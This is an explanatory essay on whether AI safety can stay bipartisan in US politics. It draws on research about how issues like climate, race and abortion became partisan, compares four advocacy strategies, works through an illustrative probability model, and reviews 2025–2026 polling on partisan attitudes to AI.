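# Keeping AI safety bipartisan: lessons from climate change and other issues that split the parties

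## How a political issue becomes partisan

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. Its advocates ask legislatures for laws on matters such as testing and outside audits of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Many advocates want the subject to remain bipartisan, or cross-party, meaning that substantial numbers in each main party support it. They fear it will follow climate change, the best-known issue on which the American parties moved apart. The parties already differ on some AI questions.

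Political scientists have long studied how issues become partisan, mostly using the examples of race, abortion, war and welfare. The classic work predates the politics of AI, but it provides the vocabulary and describes the steps in fairly detailed terms.

### Why support from both parties matters in Washington

A bill passes the US Senate by a simple majority, but the chamber must usually vote to end debate first, and that takes 60 of the 100 senators. A minority of 41 can therefore block most bills, a tactic called the filibuster. Budget bills that go through a procedure called reconciliation are exempt, but a safety standard for AI developers would mostly not qualify because it has little direct effect on the budget. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. The president can also veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.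 A president can act alone by executive order, but the next president can revoke the order in a day, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's order on AI. Statutes last longer because repeal faces the same obstacles as passage. One party can sometimes manage without the other. Democrats enacted the Affordable Care Act, their health insurance law, in 2010 without a Republican vote, and it survived a Republican attempt at repeal in 2017. But they had passed it in the Senate with exactly 60 votes from their own side.

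### Disagreement and dislike

Polarization happens when the parties, or their supporters, move to opposite sides of an issue. Politicians can polarize without voters doing so. Researchers can see division among politicians in congressional votes. Among voters, they usually measure the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the two parties' supporters on a survey question. If 70% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favour a law, the gap is 25 points.

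Scholars disagree about how far American voters have followed their politicians in becoming polarized. Morris Fiorina and Samuel Abrams argued in 2009 that the political elite is polarized and the mass public far less so, in a passage quoted in the lecture slides for UNCW's *Public Opinion and the Media*. According to *Neither influence nor selection*, Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders hold that the divisions now reach most of the population, and that the gap between Republicans and Democrats was more than twice as large in 2004 as in 1972.

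Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters, whatever the issue. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. Two neighbours can agree about a law on AI testing and still distrust each other because of how they vote. In theory, this dislike can create disagreement where none existed. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* models people choosing between two options, drawn towards their own party's choice and away from the other party's. If both parties start evenly split and a few members of one party switch, the parties in the model drift to opposite sides.

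### From obscure question to party position

Most public questions never become partisan. Officials and specialists deal with them, and few voters notice. *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) describes how the others do. Politicians change their positions first, and the public comes to see that the parties differ. People who care about the issue then feel warmer towards one party and colder towards the other, and eventually party loyalty and opinion on the issue line up.

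They tested the sequence on racial desegregation, using votes in Congress from 1945 to 1980 and national election surveys. At the start Republicans, still the party of Lincoln, voted more liberally on race than Democrats, whose congressional ranks included a large southern bloc. By the end Democrats voted more liberally. The turn in the Senate came after the 1958 elections, when liberal Democrats replaced many racially liberal northern Republicans. In 1960, when a survey asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 22.7% named the Democrats, 21.3% named the Republicans, and 55.9% saw no difference. Opinion among the parties' supporters moved about four years behind the Senate, and the gap between them kept growing in the 1970s, when race had lost much of its salience (the weight that voters or politicians give to an issue). In the statistical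 model, perceiving a difference between the parties affected opinion only through people's feelings about the parties.

This evidence covers one issue in one country, and the surveys were so sparse that Carmines and Stimson had to assume some series did not change between election years. The order of events fits their account, but a common cause could also explain it, such as the civil rights movement influencing both politicians and voters.

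Positions pass from politicians to voters through party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders that tell its supporters where the party stands. A cue can work very fast. In August 1971 President Nixon, a Republican, announced wage and price controls, which his administration had until then avoided. A survey of political activists was under way at the time. *The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) reports that support among Republican activists went from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while the public as a whole moved by about 10 points.

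The political scientist John Zaller built the standard model of this process. People receive political messages roughly in proportion to the attention they pay, accept those that fit their existing loyalties, and answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind first. When leaders of both parties agree on a policy, support for it rises with attention to politics. When leaders disagree, the most attentive voters divide most sharply. Vietnam showed both patterns. In 1964 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to authorise force. Over the next two years, moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war because pro-war messages were still more prominent, while highly informed liberals had begun to hear antiwar voices on their own side and turned against it. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), a reassessment of his theory, Zaller argues that this pattern would not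 have appeared if people had reasoned their way slowly to a view. The case also shows that consensus among politicians can break down, as the near-unanimity of 1964 did.

Experiments can separate the effect of a party cue from that of the policy. In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave strongly partisan students a made-up newspaper report on a state welfare plan. One version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, full medical insurance and college tuition. The other paid $250, with partial insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Cohen also varied whether 95% of House Democrats or 95% of House Republicans reportedly backed the plan. On a seven-point scale, liberals rated a plan 5.46 on average if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated a plan 5.49 if Republicans supported it and 2.69 if Republicans opposed it. The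 plan's generosity had no direct effect on either group's ratings.

In a further experiment, liberal students who saw no party labels preferred the generous plan to the harsh one, by 4.75 to 3.31. When the harsh plan was labelled as Democratic and the generous one as Republican, they preferred the harsh plan, by 5.00 to 3.20. Careless reading does not seem to explain this, because conservative students in another version reported as much effort, and remembered as many details, with labels as without. Participants said the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government had shaped their opinions, and they put the parties' views near the bottom among the influences.

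The result is striking, but the samples were small (28 to 79 students in each study), Cohen chose students with strong views, and the parties in the reports were almost unanimous. Other studies have found a larger role for policy content. Bullock (2011) found that people rarely know much about a policy, but when they do, the information affects their attitudes at least as much as party cues. According to Tappin and McKay's *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence* (2026), the influence of cues varies dramatically with context. In their experiment, as described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear policy information made people less likely to follow the party, while encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. Outside the laboratory, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences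 in Retrenching the Welfare State*, found that Finnish voters' preferences shifted when their own party launched welfare reforms. So party cues matter most when people know little about a policy, as is usual with a new and technical issue.

Coppock (2025) reanalyses a set of survey experiments and confirms that a party's support for a policy raises approval among its own voters and lowers it among the other party's. An early endorsement from a prominent politician therefore gains support in one party and loses it in the other, unless someone from the other party endorses the policy too.

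Zaller has changed his mind about where politicians get their positions. His 1992 theory gave the leading role to science-minded experts, who worked out policies that politicians and then voters adopted. He now gives that role to interest groups and activists, whom he and his co-authors call policy demanders. These are people devoted to a particular issue who work their way into a party to get its candidates to commit to their position. Abortion is his main example. Feminists fought for a place in the Democratic Party against resistance from union leaders and some civil rights leaders, and from 1976 they could ensure that its presidential nominees supported abortion rights. The Republican Party of the 1960s had little interest in restricting abortion. Religious conservatives changed that when they became active in its presidential nominations in the 1980s and its congressional nominations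 in the 1990s. In a panel of voters that Zaller cites, the correlation between party loyalty and abortion opinion rose from 0.07 in 1982 to 0.22 in 1997. Among the best informed, it rose from 0.04 to 0.36.

The issue could have become partisan even if nobody wanted it to. Each group worked with the party that gave it the best chance of winning, and the two parties ended up with opposite commitments. Any movement that finds one party more welcoming, including AI safety, will be tempted to do the same.

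The theory has limits on the voters' side too. People who already care a great deal about an issue may change parties instead of changing their minds, as some did over abortion. Zaller concedes that many voters repeat their party's line in surveys without basing their votes on it, and that politicians often anticipate what the public will punish. Leaders therefore choose positions with the next election in mind.

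Once a party has become closely associated with an issue, the public may start to trust it more on that issue out of habit. Political scientists call this issue ownership. Americans have tended to trust Democrats more on health care, for example, and Republicans more on national security. Ownership gives the trusted party a reason to talk about the issue and its opponents a reason to change the subject or recast it as a fight over something they own, such as taxes. This is awkward for advocates outside the parties, because speeches by the party that owns the issue remind the other party's voters that it belongs to their opponents.

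### An experiment on chance and early movers

Carmines and Stimson thought an issue's rise was almost impossible to predict, even though it looked inevitable afterward. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked whether luck could also decide which party ends up on which side. They recruited 4,581 Americans online, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, for two experiments. Participants agreed or disagreed with statements on unfamiliar issues that might become controversial, such as a ban on cryptocurrencies and the use of robot lawyers. The researchers had chosen the 20 statements because they had little party slant, though none was entirely free of it.

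The first experiment randomly split 2,271 people among ten separate "worlds" of about 230 each, so that the same process could play out several times independently. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement. The text was blue if that was the Democrats, red if it was the Republicans, and purple if the two were level. Each answer updated this signal for the next person in the same world. In the two control worlds the text was always purple, so participants learned nothing about earlier answers.

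The parties did not differ significantly on any statement in the control worlds, but they often did in the other eight. The average gap there was more than twice as large, at 29 points among strong party identifiers and 21 among weaker ones, against about 10 and 8 in the controls. But on 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more supportive in at least one world and Republicans in at least one other. One statement, on student character, had majority support from Democrats and opposition from Republicans in one world, and the reverse in four others. Across pairs of the eight worlds, the more supportive party changed 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

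Early answers did much to determine how the parties split. The party gap among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came after (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation). The gap in the control worlds, which measures how far a statement appealed to one party on its merits, predicted the later gap much less well. The paper gives this second correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

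The second experiment weakens the result. Its 2,310 participants played for a $100 prize by predicting which party would favour each statement, but first had to pick an explanation for the party pattern they saw. The researchers expected this step to strengthen the influence of earlier answers. Instead, 38% of predictions went against those answers, apparently because participants were now thinking about what each party would naturally like. The later answers correlated at only 0.42 with the first ten, and the control worlds became the better guide, with a correlation of 0.69.

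*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a recent reanalysis, identifies when an early lead lasts among people choosing one after another between two options. Its condition compares two quantities. The first, *d*, is the probability of choosing the more appealing option minus the probability of choosing the other when both are equally popular. The second, *M*, is the jump in the probability of choosing an option when it moves from just behind to just ahead. If *M* is larger than *d*, the less appealing option can hold a majority permanently. The chance of that is at least 13% when *M* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.1. Across three sets of experiments, the less appealing option ended ahead in at least one run in 28 of the 29 cases where *M* exceeded *d*, and in 5 of the 26 where it did not.

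In Macy's data, with the measures adapted to two parties, the side with less natural support came out ahead at least once on 19 of the 20 statements. But participants saw only which party led, so a lead of one point looked the same as a lead of fifty. In another of the experiments, on matters of taste, participants saw the actual counts. The researchers gave the less popular option a false head start of about 110 choices to 10, and it still lost its lead on all seven questions. Macy and colleagues defend their design by arguing that people in ordinary life know which party backs an idea but seldom know by how much. This argument seems right for most news about legislation, but it isn't a finding.

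If the result carries over to politics, there is a short time when chance can decide which party an issue with little natural party slant becomes tied to, depending on who first visibly supports it. Advocates therefore have reason to act early and recruit from both parties at the start. The result gives no similar reason for hope on an issue that touches something a party already cares about strongly, such as the size of government. Macy and colleagues acknowledge that deep religious and ideological commitments shape opinion on such issues.

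The experiment also left out most of what the political scientists describe, including party leaders, lobbyists, news reports and campaigns, and participants never spoke to one another. Chance decided who answered first, whereas in politics the first movers choose themselves, often because they have a stake in the outcome, and opponents organise in response. The design also could not show how an issue stays bipartisan, because the screen turned blue even if 80% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans agreed with a statement. Macy and colleagues did not test the different signal that voters get from a bill with sponsors from both parties.

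## Four views on how AI safety should deal with the parties

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They still cannot pass AI laws alone, because President Trump keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*) until his term ends in January 2029, and the Senate filibuster remains in place.

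Advocates of AI safety disagreed about how to deal with the parties well before the election, and the result has not settled the argument. Some want to keep both parties on board, even if progress is slower. Others want to unite left-wing and right-wing critics of the technology companies. A third group wants Democrats to lead and Republicans to suffer politically for standing in the way. A fourth thinks the worry about polarization is based on a misreading of what happened with climate change.

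### Keep both parties on board

Advocates who hold this view want a sponsor from each party for every bill they endorse, and they want the movement to talk about little besides AI risk. Shortly before the 2024 election, the Center for AI Policy's *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks* (2024) pointed out that President Biden had spoken about AI safety at the United Nations and that Ivanka Trump had drawn attention to an essay predicting artificial general intelligence by 2027. Advocates still argued that the issue was bipartisan after Trump returned to office. Brad Carson, a Democrat who leads the advocacy group Public First with the Republican Chris Stewart, said in Raw Story's *'Transcends party labels'*, "This issue is one that transcends party labels."

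*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that advocates should say little about politics beyond AI safety. It separates "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing, treaties and compute governance (control of the chips and data centres that AI needs), from "hobby politics", such as an advocate's opinions on immigration or on housing in San Francisco. The movement has to discuss licensing and treaties because it wants them from governments, but its members can avoid posting about immigration, and each post makes them less credible to people who don't already agree with them. Supporters of this rule compare an advocate who ignores it to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth in 2035 and then argues online about zoning, leading listeners to wonder whether she believes her own warning.

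These advocates treat climate change as a warning. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* reports that half of the public grew more sceptical of human-caused climate change even as the evidence and expert opinion converged. Climate campaigners had about as universal a message as possible, but the issue still split the parties. Companies that stood to lose from carbon taxes and drilling limits spent decades presenting climate as a left-wing cause, and campaigners who took up other left-wing causes made that easier. On this view, cross-party support therefore needs constant work, including finding Republican champions and giving each party reasons to care that come from its own commitments.

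Similar advice came from the right. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay from just after the 2024 election, takes major AI risks seriously and expects Republicans to be better placed than Democrats to deal with them. It criticizes the Biden administration for attaching every other progressive goal to its AI policy. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute NIST, which advised developers to talk to environmental groups, among others, about trade-offs involving equity and the planet. The essay concludes that this approach "already has polarized a huge swath of Republicans against AI safety", and it recommends narrow, tactical alliances on specific issues. It offers no survey to back the claim about Republicans, though some did want to disband the government's AI Safety Institute.

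Politicians can agree with a cause that everyone supports and still do nothing about it. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged in 2024 that several bipartisan bills existed but none looked likely to become law. Requiring a sponsor from each party also gives the less willing party a veto over what advocates can ask for. The president, who now leads that party, has declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

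Defenders answer that the veto exists whether or not advocates respect it, because no bill can become law until 2029 without Republican help. Some Republicans are willing to help. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has introduced a bill to impose new liability on AI developers, and the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* names the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and children's safety bills as the kind of bipartisan proposal that the 60-vote rule favours. This answer is convincing for measures that some Republicans already like. It doesn't help advocates who think the danger calls for a halt to advanced AI development, because it is much harder to win Republican support for a halt when the party's president wants to speed development up.

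People also disagree about how narrow the mission should be. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends a broad movement that covers spam, job losses and human extinction, on the grounds that this avoids infighting and makes the message simpler. This conflicts with "no second cause" less than it seems to, since job losses from AI are an AI issue and San Francisco's housing is not. But job losses bring in labour unions, whose closest allies are Democrats.

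### Build on critics of Big Tech in both parties

This strategy builds on existing anger at large technology companies. Anti-Big Tech conservatives want government to restrain them, often to protect children, families or workers. Progressive anti-monopolists see concentrated corporate power as the main problem with AI. The two groups can vote for the same restraints without sharing a philosophy.

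Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that the conservative half of the alliance was outspoken a year before the midterms. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told him that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because "his primary adviser is a representative of Big Tech", meaning David Sacks, the investor then advising Trump on technology. Toscano wanted the president to listen instead to the child-safety movement, religious Americans and workers. Weigel also cited a poll for the public relations firm Edelman in which only 32% of Americans were confident about AI and 17% wanted more of it in everyday life.

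On the left, Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, talks about protecting Americans from "AI billionaires". *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) treats these "AI Populists" and their "MAGA Populist" counterparts as two of six factions in AI politics, separate from the AI safety movement. So the AI safety movement would be joining a fight that others had started.

Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* made a related plea for common ground between two camps that favour regulating AI. People who study present harms from AI, such as biased hiring software, and people who fear catastrophe had been attacking each other while technology companies and investors prepared to oppose any controls. The article argued that these opponents would not distinguish between the two camps, whose politics differ. The first camp's concerns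 about labour, race and the environment echo the contemporary left, while many who fear catastrophe are closer to libertarians in the technology industry or to national security hawks.

The approach succeeded in 2025, when an alliance formed to defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws and the proposal failed. In *The Flood*, Leicht, who writes on AI policy, describes the alliance's range as "almost impossibly broad", from people who would fit in at a Democratic convention to people who would fit in at Breitbart News, the pro-Trump website. But he also criticizes the alliance because he thinks it is built to block things and cannot make a deal.

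Leicht's evidence is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The draft would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, made them easier to enforce, and given more money and authority to the federal centre that sets AI standards. In return, the industry would have got preemption, a federal rule that overrides many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group with links to Public First, paid for adverts against Trahan that attacked preemption and did not mention the draft's safety provisions. Leicht attributes this to the alliance's membership. He argues that child-safety groups, unions and populists would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI, so safety advocates who depend on them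 cannot either. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he worries more broadly that as AI becomes a more prominent political issue, groups with a weak grasp of the technology will gain power, and the people who understand it best will end up on the margins of their own side.

Leicht doesn't think the alliance's choice was unreasonable. Its members expected stronger state laws and growing public interest to improve the terms of any later deal. He also concedes that the draft was probably never going to pass. Events so far support the alliance's bet. According to the National Law Review, Congress is now far less likely to preempt state laws, since Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. But there is still no federal safety law, and it's hard to know how much harm the delay has done.

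A more serious problem is that the allies may not share safety advocates' concern. Many critics on the left think AI is overhyped, or even close to a scam, so they have little reason to worry about systems that escape human control. Some safety advocates reply that the most likely catastrophe begins with a few people using AI to gain extreme power over everyone else. If they are right, hostility to corporate power is a better basis for the alliance than it first appears.

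### Let the Democrats lead and make opposition costly

Supporters of making AI safety one party's issue think that laws pass when politicians fear losing elections, and that polite agreement has rarely produced them. They argue that if a party makes AI regulation its own, it will campaign on it, fund it and punish opponents, and it won't have to give up parts of its bill to win the other party's votes.

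The midterms encouraged them. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, supported candidates who favoured limits on AI and data centres, and it won all six races in which it spent money (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). Its co-founder Rob Flaherty called the issue "a jump ball" at the start of the campaign and credited Trump with handing Democrats the lead (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). Another co-founder, Karthik Ganapathy, said of the Republicans, "I'd rather be us than them."

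Senator Chris Murphy had made the long-term case in The Bulwark's *Dems to America*, predicting that AI's cultural and economic impact would be "the biggest issue in politics over the next decade". Heer (2025), in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, had already accused the party's leaders of following industry money when voters wanted them to get tough. An op-ed in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, urged Democrats to fill the gap Trump left by threatening states over their AI safety laws without offering a credible federal framework.

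The tactic of punishing politicians who oppose a cause is borrowed from industry, and danieleth explains how it works in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. A super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, advertises for politicians who support its cause and against those who don't. The aim is to make politicians expect their position to help or hurt them, whether or not the adverts change voters' minds about the cause. The crypto industry did this in 2024, technology investors and the president of OpenAI set out to copy it for AI, and safety advocates then set up super PACs of their own.

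Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a House primary in 2026 after the industry spent heavily against him. He nonetheless told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign".

The election may not have had much to do with AI. Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in Texas and South Carolina, so a group that backed Democrats was likely to win most of its races anyway. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people cited government corruption or the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks call the effect on the congressional results unclear, although they work for an AI safety organisation and might have been glad to claim more. Voters may also have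 been thinking of electricity bills, and people who oppose a local data centre don't necessarily support safety tests for frontier models.

The party also has to agree on a position on AI to lead with. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a split between Democrats who wanted a populist campaign against technology billionaires and those who preferred to stay friendly to innovation. In August, three months before the election, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) criticized the party for still not having set out a vision for AI. Since the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Casar has endorsed the idea. Other Democrats want technical standards, a licensing system, or federal charters like those of banks. Even if the party united, a veto or a filibuster could still block its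 bills.

Supporters reply that Democrats don't need the president's signature to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. House committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Supporters also expect the pressure to change Republicans' positions. Some Republicans, most notably Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, have already distanced themselves from Trump's position.

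This second reply points to a conflict in the strategy between passing a safety law and electing Democrats. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, calls AI a rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation. If he is right, Republicans can remove the Democrats' advantage by backing regulation too. That would help a safety law, but a Democratic strategist may prefer that Republicans keep opposing it. The risk of a lasting split is greatest if the Democratic label starts to put Republican voters off regulation, as the experiments on party cues suggest it could.

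Democrats were not always the obvious party to lead on AI safety. Odd anon, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, once expected the right to become the more pro-safety side, citing an Ipsos poll in which 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that uncontrollable effects of AI might put humanity's future at risk. In another survey, 31% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats were very worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. The parties' current positions owe a good deal to one president's alliance with the industry, and a different Republican nominee could change them in 2028.

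### Stop worrying about the climate comparison

Some participants in the movement's online debates think the climate analogy has done more harm than good. They make three claims.

The most important view is that advocates have little control over polarization. Companies that expect to lose money will try to divide the parties whatever advocates say. Regulation already divides Republicans from Democrats, and a two-party system with primary elections splits each new issue the same way once enough voters care about it. On this view, AI will become partisan when it matters enough to voters, perhaps by 2028, and careful social media posts will not prevent that. This implies that advocates should try to pass useful laws quietly before then, while few voters are paying attention.

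They also say that polarization does less harm than people think. Climate policy has advanced in most of the world, with broad agreement between countries and, they claim, between the parties within most countries. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* makes the optimistic case in detail. A solar panel in 1975 cost about 400 times as much as when the essay appeared. Since 1975, governments have signed the Kyoto and Paris agreements, and large carmakers have announced an end to petrol engines. The essay also praises the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, for its scale and for the well-designed provisions that patient advocacy groups had prepared.

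Their remaining complaint is about false balance, which means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence clearly favours one. Journalists did this for years with smoking and climate change. Advocates who fear looking partisan could make the same mistake by presenting a serious danger as one opinion among several, or by toning down a criticism because it falls mostly on one party.

The strongest argument against the optimistic account comes from the account itself. Climate policy got past its opponents partly because clean energy became cheap enough to compete on price. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* doubts that safe AI will ever become more profitable than unsafe AI, and it expects AI to move faster than the climate does. AI safety would therefore depend more on legislation, and a decade of deadlock would do more harm. American politics also matters more for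 AI than for climate, because many of the leading developers are American. The Inflation Reduction Act passed without a Republican vote, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its clean energy tax credits.

The claim about control is harder to judge. Zaller's account of abortion partly supports it, since nobody planned the outcome, but activists' choices still shaped that outcome, just as the early answers shaped the results of Macy's experiment. Advocates might be able to postpone a split even if they can't prevent one forever, and a delay would be valuable if the most important decisions about AI are made within the next few years. People who hold this view and recommend quiet legislation seem to accept that advocates can influence the timing.

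A bill can have a Republican sponsor without anyone compromising on the facts. The danger is more specific than the false-balance argument suggests. A group that needs an administration's goodwill has a reason to criticize it less in public, and members of the other party will notice.

### The charge that AI safety is already partisan or self-interested

Many conservatives think it is too late to keep AI safety neutral because it never was, and some see it as a left-wing project. According to *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, Republicans had come to see the movement as "a progressive cultural cause" or as another attempt to have technology companies censor speech, and they were "not wholly wrong". The essay blamed federal guidance and state laws that mixed catastrophic risk with bias and equity, and it described the movement itself as largely aligned with the left in mood.

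Others see AI safety as a corporate project. In October 2025 David Sacks accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. This view is widespread among investors and technology executives on the right, whose belief Gage summarises as "regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China". The argument is that large developers can afford auditors and lawyers but start-ups can't.

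Both versions have some factual support. Miller and colleagues report that Public First has ties to Anthropic. Leicht warns that a tight cluster of funders associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety, gives opponents an easy target. But the loudest promoters of the corporate version are investors in AI companies who would also benefit from the policy they recommend. Either side could still be right about whether a particular rule would keep small firms out, because that depends on the rule. For example, a law that covers only the most expensive models would exempt most start-ups.

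Each strategy answers a different part of the charge. A narrow mission with Republican sponsors is a good reply to the claim that AI safety is a vehicle for progressive causes, but it doesn't address criticism of the movement's funding. An alliance with critics of Big Tech answers that criticism better, because it is hard to accuse Hawley or a labour union of working for Anthropic. Toscano in effect turned the accusation round when he called Sacks the representative of Big Tech. But the alliance's unions and civil rights groups make the movement look more left-wing. Advocates who want Democrats to lead mostly accept the partisan label and bet that voters will like it. Those who reject the climate comparison would say that opponents will make this charge against any movement that threatens their profits, so advocates should not design their strategy around it.

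### An illustrative calculation

A simple model, with probabilities invented for illustration, shows what the choice between a cross-party law and a party-line law depends on.

Suppose a cross-party law has a 10% chance of passing in each of the next four Congresses, a period of eight years, and nobody repeals it afterwards. The chance that it fails in all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the chance that it passes is about 34%.

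A party-line law gets one opportunity in the same eight years, when one party controls Congress and the White House. Suppose it has a 30% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 25% chance that the other party later repeals it. The chance that it passes and survives is 0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5%.

The cross-party route comes out ahead with these numbers, but the margin depends on *p*, the chance of a cross-party law in each Congress, which nobody knows. The two routes are equal when 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.225, or when *p* is about 6%. Someone who thinks the chance is nearer 3% should prefer the party-line law.

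The model leaves out several things that advocates argue about:

- **Content.** A compromise is usually weaker. With the figures above, the cross-party law is the better bet only if it is worth at least about 65% as much as the party-line law (22.5 divided by 34.4).
- **Deadlines.** A law that passes in 2034 is little use against a danger that arrives in 2028. Half of the cross-party law's total chance comes in the later years: it has a 19% chance of passing in the first two Congresses.
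- **The veto.** Trump can block a Democratic party-line law until January 2029, so that route is closed for the whole of the first Congress. After that Democrats would need to win the presidency, hold both chambers, and either find 60 votes in the Senate or change its rules. The 30% has to cover all of this.
- **Linked failures.** The model treats each Congress as a fresh start. Suppose instead there is an even chance that cross-party agreement is impossible throughout, and otherwise a 20% chance in each Congress. The average is still 10%, but the chance of a law over eight years falls to about 30%.

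Advocates can also try both. If they pursue a cross-party law in the first, third and fourth Congresses and a party-line law in the second, the chance of at least one lasting law rises to about 44%, provided that the party-line attempt does no damage. If the attempt makes any later cross-party law impossible, the chance drops to about 30%, which is below the 34% for the cross-party route alone. The combined plan is better as long as the chance of a cross-party law in each later Congress stays above about 3%. The harm from a partisan fight therefore depends on how much it reduces later cooperation, a political effect that this calculation can't estimate.

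### The factual questions that divide the views

The advocates mostly want the same laws but disagree about a few factual questions. Evidence from other issues can help answer each one.

One question is why climate became a party issue in the United States. Jeffrey Heninger's history of American environmentalism emphasizes the movement's alliance with Democrats. If that alliance was decisive, keeping both parties on board is worth a lot of effort. If fossil fuel companies and existing attitudes to regulation would have divided the parties anyway, advocates can worry less about their own conduct and should prepare for a fight.

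Another question is whether the messenger or the wording matters. Conservative spokespeople might reach Republicans whom other advocates cannot, and so might moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy from the audience's values instead of the speaker's. The cross-party strategy relies on something like this working on legislators as well as survey respondents. If neither has much effect, the argument for electoral pressure gets stronger.

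It also matters whether some dangers remain a concern of both parties. Members of both have at times supported government action on nuclear weapons, asteroids and engineered diseases. Loss of control over AI might belong with these, as a threat that would harm everyone equally. Or voters might see it mainly as a question of regulating an industry, which the parties have fought over for a century.

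The last question is whether alliances with factions raise the risk of a split. Populists on the left and right might balance each other and show voters that the issue belongs to neither party. They might also bring demands that safety advocates cannot refuse, or one wing might leave after an election and the movement would be allied only with the other. The 2026 campaign is a first test, but Democrats did so well overall that it will be hard to tell what the alliances contributed.

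## How far the two parties already differ on AI

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, and similar shares of each worry about the technology. The parties' voters differ more on whether to slow AI down, whether to work with other countries, and how much the issue affects their vote. Their leaders are even further apart, mainly because President Trump has committed himself to faster development.

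Pollsters word their questions differently, and most of their samples include only a few hundred people from each party. A five-point gap in a single poll may therefore be noise.

### Concern about AI

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in earlier years. The Democratic figure rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while the Republican figure fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. A Republican lead of about 13 points in 2023 had disappeared by 2025.

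Since then Democrats have usually been a little more worried. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be positive, negative or equally both. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative impact in February and March 2026, compared with 41% and 36% in June and July. The samples were 1,330 and 1,320, and most people took part in both.

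The parties differed much more on the speed of AI development. In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute, asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. About three-quarters of Democrats answered "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Trump had by then publicly opposed slowing down, so the question was close to a current dispute between the parties.

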